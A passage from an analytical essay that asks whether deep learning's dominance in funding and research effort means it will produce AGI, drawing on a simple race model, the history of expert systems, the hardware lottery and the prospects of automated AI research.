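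But a field can cover many topics and still use very few methods. If every researcher used the same type of network, some for brain scans, some for translation and some for advertising, the field would still look diverse by these measures. They may miss much of the concentration in methods, which is what matters here.

Relative to other organisations, companies took part in AI preprints about ten times as often as in the other preprints. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics, with more work on recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips and less on symbolic techniques. The difference is less certain when they compare individual organisations and allow for how much each one publishes. Only five of their 18 estimates of this kind differ from zero at the 5% significance level, although all five suggest that companies are narrower.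 MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, as were Google and Microsoft. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation if leading universities concentrate in the same way.

All these counts predate ChatGPT. They describe how the imbalance began, and the present one is probably greater.

### Following the money

OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026. Start-ups founded by well-known researchers who wanted to try something else have raised much less.

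| Company and founder | Approximate funding | Approach | Neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | $3 billion by April 2025 | mostly secret | very probably |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | $1 billion in 2026 | world models | yes |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | $1 billion in 2026 | reinforcement learning | yes |
| Symbolica, George Morgan | $33 million by 2024 | mathematical structure built into models | partly |

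OpenAI alone therefore raised about 24 times as much in one year as the three largest of these companies had raised in total. Much of OpenAI's money will go towards serving customers, though, which does little to bring AGI closer. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $2 billion on running its models for users. It has many more users now. Even if only a quarter of the $122 billion went to research, that would be about $30 billion, six times what the three start-ups raised.

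These start-ups are also poor examples of rivals to deep learning. Transformer reports that most companies trying to move beyond language models are working on world models or reinforcement learning, both of which normally use neural networks. An AGI from LeCun's company would still count as deep learning on the all-neural reading. Even Chollet's company, Ndea, combines program synthesis with deep learning. A more typical sum for companies that want to build in symbolic structure is $33 million, and OpenAI raised about 3,700 times as much.

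Sarma and colleagues regard investment as a useful signal for forecasting AGI, because investors have their own money at stake. Investment is some evidence, but investors are betting on profits, and a company could earn them large returns by selling programming assistants without ever building an AGI. The sums also exaggerate the difference in confidence. Early research needs fewer chips than a service with hundreds of millions of users, so an investor who gives a billion dollars to a company without a product may have a great deal of confidence in it.

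### A race between two methods

A simple model can show how far greater effort makes up for a worse method. It is only an illustration, and none of its inputs is a measurement. Suppose that one group works on neural networks and another on a rival method. Each group has a constant chance of reaching AGI at any moment, and neither group's chance depends on what the other does. The neural group puts in *r* times as much effort. With equal effort, the rival group would succeed at *k* times the neural group's rate. The probability that the neural group gets there first is then:

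P = r^a / (r^a + k)

The exponent *a* describes the returns to effort. If *a* is 1, a hundred times the effort makes success a hundred times as likely in any short period. But researchers duplicate each other's work, and many wait for the same scarce chips, so *a* is probably below 1. If it is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes success only ten times as likely.

With *r* = 100 and *a* = 0.5, the neural group has a 10/(10 + 1) = 91% chance of winning against an equally good method. If the rival method is ten times better for the same effort, the chance falls to 10/(10 + 10) = 50%. The table shows other cases with the same hundredfold lead in effort.

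| Returns to effort | Equally good rival (k = 1) | Rival 10 times better | Rival 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| a = 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| a = 0.25 | 76% | 24% | 3% |

A hundredfold lead in effort helps less than it seems to unless the returns to effort are high. Someone who agrees with Gary Marcus that neural networks lack something essential would choose a large *k*. Someone impressed by the history of Go and speech recognition might choose a *k* below 1. The larger effort would then hardly matter, because neural networks would probably win without it. We can't tell from the model which of them is right.

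It also assumes that both methods can work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that neural networks can never reach AGI, however much anyone spends on them, and that the rival method would get there eventually. The neural group's chance of winning then falls from 91% to 0.7 × 91%, or about 64%, and more effort can't raise it above 70%. The assumption of a constant yearly chance of success is also doubtful, since ten years without success would be a reason to think a method had hit a limit. The model also gives no date for AGI. If both groups were ten times less likely to succeed in any given year, the neural group's chance of winning would stay the same, but reaching AGI would take about ten times as long.

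The least realistic assumption is that the two groups work independently, because researchers read each other's papers and change jobs.

### When a large field adopts a rival's idea

A large company that sees a better idea elsewhere can copy it or hire the people who had it. If the idea becomes popular, researchers will probably go on calling the result deep learning. We can call this absorption by recruitment, to distinguish it from a network absorbing a tool by learning to do the tool's work itself. Recruitment changes the field, but the network may have learned nothing new.

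World models, the focus of LeCun's company, are a current example. Transformer notes that Google DeepMind announced its own plans for large models that simulate the world at the start of 2025. If those plans succeed, most people will credit the current paradigm, even though critics of language models often recommend world models.

The neural group can also improve its chances by copying the rival method. Suppose the rival method is ten times better and the neural group has a 50% chance of winning. If the neural group adopts that method immediately and keeps its hundredfold lead in effort, its chance returns to 91%, but it wins with the rival method. The imbalance in effort therefore better predicts which organisations will build AGI than how the AGI will work.

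Genewein and colleagues nearly build this kind of absorption into their definitions. They count an idea as an evolution of the paradigm if a very large research community is working on it with frontier models, so an idea can stop being a paradigm shift merely because more people have taken it up. The distinction is unclear even for world models, since they treat explicit ones as a possible paradigm shift but robust internal ones as part of the paradigm's evolution.

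DeepMind's forecast may be true by definition, because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm so broadly that almost any system that learns would fit. Suppose that in 2032 a company builds an AGI by combining a transformer with a program search designed by people, and that the system does not work without the search. The forecast would be correct, but so would Marcus, who has said for years that neural networks need symbolic machinery.

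The forecast has some content, since a successful descendant of the old expert systems would refute it. The breadth of the definition also suits its purpose, because many of the same precautions apply to any system that learns. But the forecast can't settle whether deep learning alone will lead to artificial general intelligence, even though people cite it in that dispute.

Forecasters could make a useful prediction by specifying in advance which components they allow. For example, they could predict that the first AGI will keep at least 90% of its score on an agreed set of tasks after engineers remove every hand-written reasoning component. Researchers could then check the result with the test for absorbed tools. This prediction could easily be wrong, which makes it more useful than the almost certain prediction that AGI will involve learning and search.

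### When the money was on the other side

In the 1980s, symbolic AI attracted much of the money and excitement. Companies built expert systems, which applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Cardon and colleagues describe one called MYCIN, which had 600 rules for diagnosing blood infections. Other systems helped customers choose computer parts or found faults in locomotives. Large firms set up AI teams, investors rushed to fund the work, and newspapers announced that intelligent machines were on their way.

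Governments paid too. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a ten-year, billion-dollar programme called Strategic Computing, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA wanted it to produce an assistant for pilots, software for managing naval battles and robotic vehicles for the army. Part of the money went to new computers and chips, so DARPA spent less than a billion dollars on expert systems.

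The market collapsed at the end of the decade. Expert systems had become extremely complicated but could still do very little, and many ran on expensive specialised workstations just as personal computers were becoming cheap. Cardon and colleagues write that by the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence".

Strategic Computing had mixed results, and *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the program's history, suggests that many of its goals may have been premature. If so, DARPA didn't necessarily back the wrong method, since neural networks would probably also have disappointed it on 1980s computers, but its money couldn't make up for whatever was missing. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no funding.

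Neural networks were also out of favor, from about 1995 to 2007. Conferences rejected papers on them, and the small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio relied on support from a Canadian research institute. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. Another recalled that when LeCun visited, nobody in the laboratory wanted to go to lunch with him. Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

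The story of a tiny minority defeating a rich majority is partly wrong, because neural networks were unfashionable among the people who awarded prizes and jobs in AI but weren't obscure. Cardon and colleagues also tracked how often other publications cited each tradition, and by that measure neural networks had overtaken symbolic AI by the mid-1990s, just as their lean years began. This is probably because many of the citations came from scientists and engineers who used small neural networks as a statistical tool, while specialists in AI and machine learning preferred other methods.

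Expert systems are good evidence that heavy funding can't guarantee success, but weaker evidence that deep learning will fail in the same way. To improve an expert system, a company had to interview more specialists, write more rules and work out how the new rules affected the old ones. Deep learning has improved for more than a decade as companies bought more computation, and they can measure the improvement before spending more. Deep learning could still reach a limit short of AGI, but investors in expert systems never had comparable evidence.

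A small group and large companies both contributed to the revival of neural networks. Hinton's group kept the method alive and proved that it worked, but companies spent billions of dollars on it before today's language models appeared. A small group might likewise find what AGI still needs, and a large company would probably develop it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, argued in her essay that chance had a lot to do with the success of neural networks. She said an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, even if another idea is better.

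Most of the methods behind deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Ordinary processors then could do only a few at once and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Graphics processors, or GPUs, can do thousands at once because engineers designed them to calculate many parts of a picture together. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

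The available tools had suited symbolic AI better. Its main programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, handled logical expressions well but were awkward for neural networks. Several ambitious computer projects of the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation project, also favoured logic programming. Hooker thinks this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

Deep learning now has the advantage, and Hooker fears that specialised chips will make it harder to try anything else. Her main example is capsule networks, which researchers designed to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, whose designers concentrated on the multiplications that standard networks need. Capsule networks are themselves neural networks, so hardware also affects which kinds of deep learning researchers pursue.

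This supports DeepMind's claim that the current paradigm will be hard to displace, but it weakens the case that the paradigm leads because it is the best. Klinger and colleagues mention a similar case from nuclear power, where early military demand favoured the light-water reactor. It then became the standard for civilian power stations although it was less suitable for them. In the race model, *k* depends on the hardware. A method might be ten times better than deep learning on chips designed for it and ten times worse on GPUs, and only the comparison on GPUs matters to most researchers.

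The hardware lottery explains the failure of rule engines less well than that of capsule networks. Rule engines run well on ordinary processors, which became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Expert systems failed mainly because people couldn't write down enough good rules, and a different chip wouldn't have solved that. Program search falls in between. Computers can test many programs at the same time, but GPUs work best when they do the same thing to many numbers, and the programs follow different steps.

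Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. So the hardware lottery is a good reason to keep working on some alternatives, but not evidence that any particular one would succeed. She expected most new chips to serve existing profitable uses, and wanted public money for the rest. Chips made from entirely new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop, which is longer than most companies will wait.

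### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could reduce several of these obstacles. A small team with an unusual idea often lacks the engineers to make it run fast on standard chips, and AI systems are already good at such work. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. If that continues, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $250 in six years. A university group could then afford as much automated research as a large company can buy now.

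Computing for experiments may remain the bottleneck. Suppose a small-scale test of a new method takes $50,000 of researchers' time and $5,000 of computing. If an AI system does the researchers' work for $500, the total falls from $55,000 to $5,500, and the same budget pays for ten tests instead of one. A large-scale test might take the same $50,000 of researchers' time but $5 million of computing, so automation would save only about 1%. Small groups would find many more promising alternatives, but the companies that own the chips would still decide which to try at full size.

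Automated researchers may also share the habits of the people they learned from. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems will, for the foreseeable future, do much the same kinds of AI research as people do. Recent AI papers are mostly about neural networks, so a system trained on those papers will probably suggest another neural network. Its owners may strengthen this tendency if they reward it for quick gains on benchmarks. A small change to a transformer can raise a score within a day, while a new method may do worse than the old one for years.

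In the race model, automation changes nothing if it multiplies both groups' efforts equally, because *r* stays the same. It helps the neural group if the leading companies keep their best systems to themselves and use them on their own methods. It helps the rivals if those companies sell access cheaply or spend part of their own automated effort on ideas their staff consider unpromising. Automated researchers have no careers to damage by spending three years on something that fails, so the main expense of such a policy is computing. To show whether automation is widening the search, companies could publish the share of their automated experiments that test something other than variations on current models.
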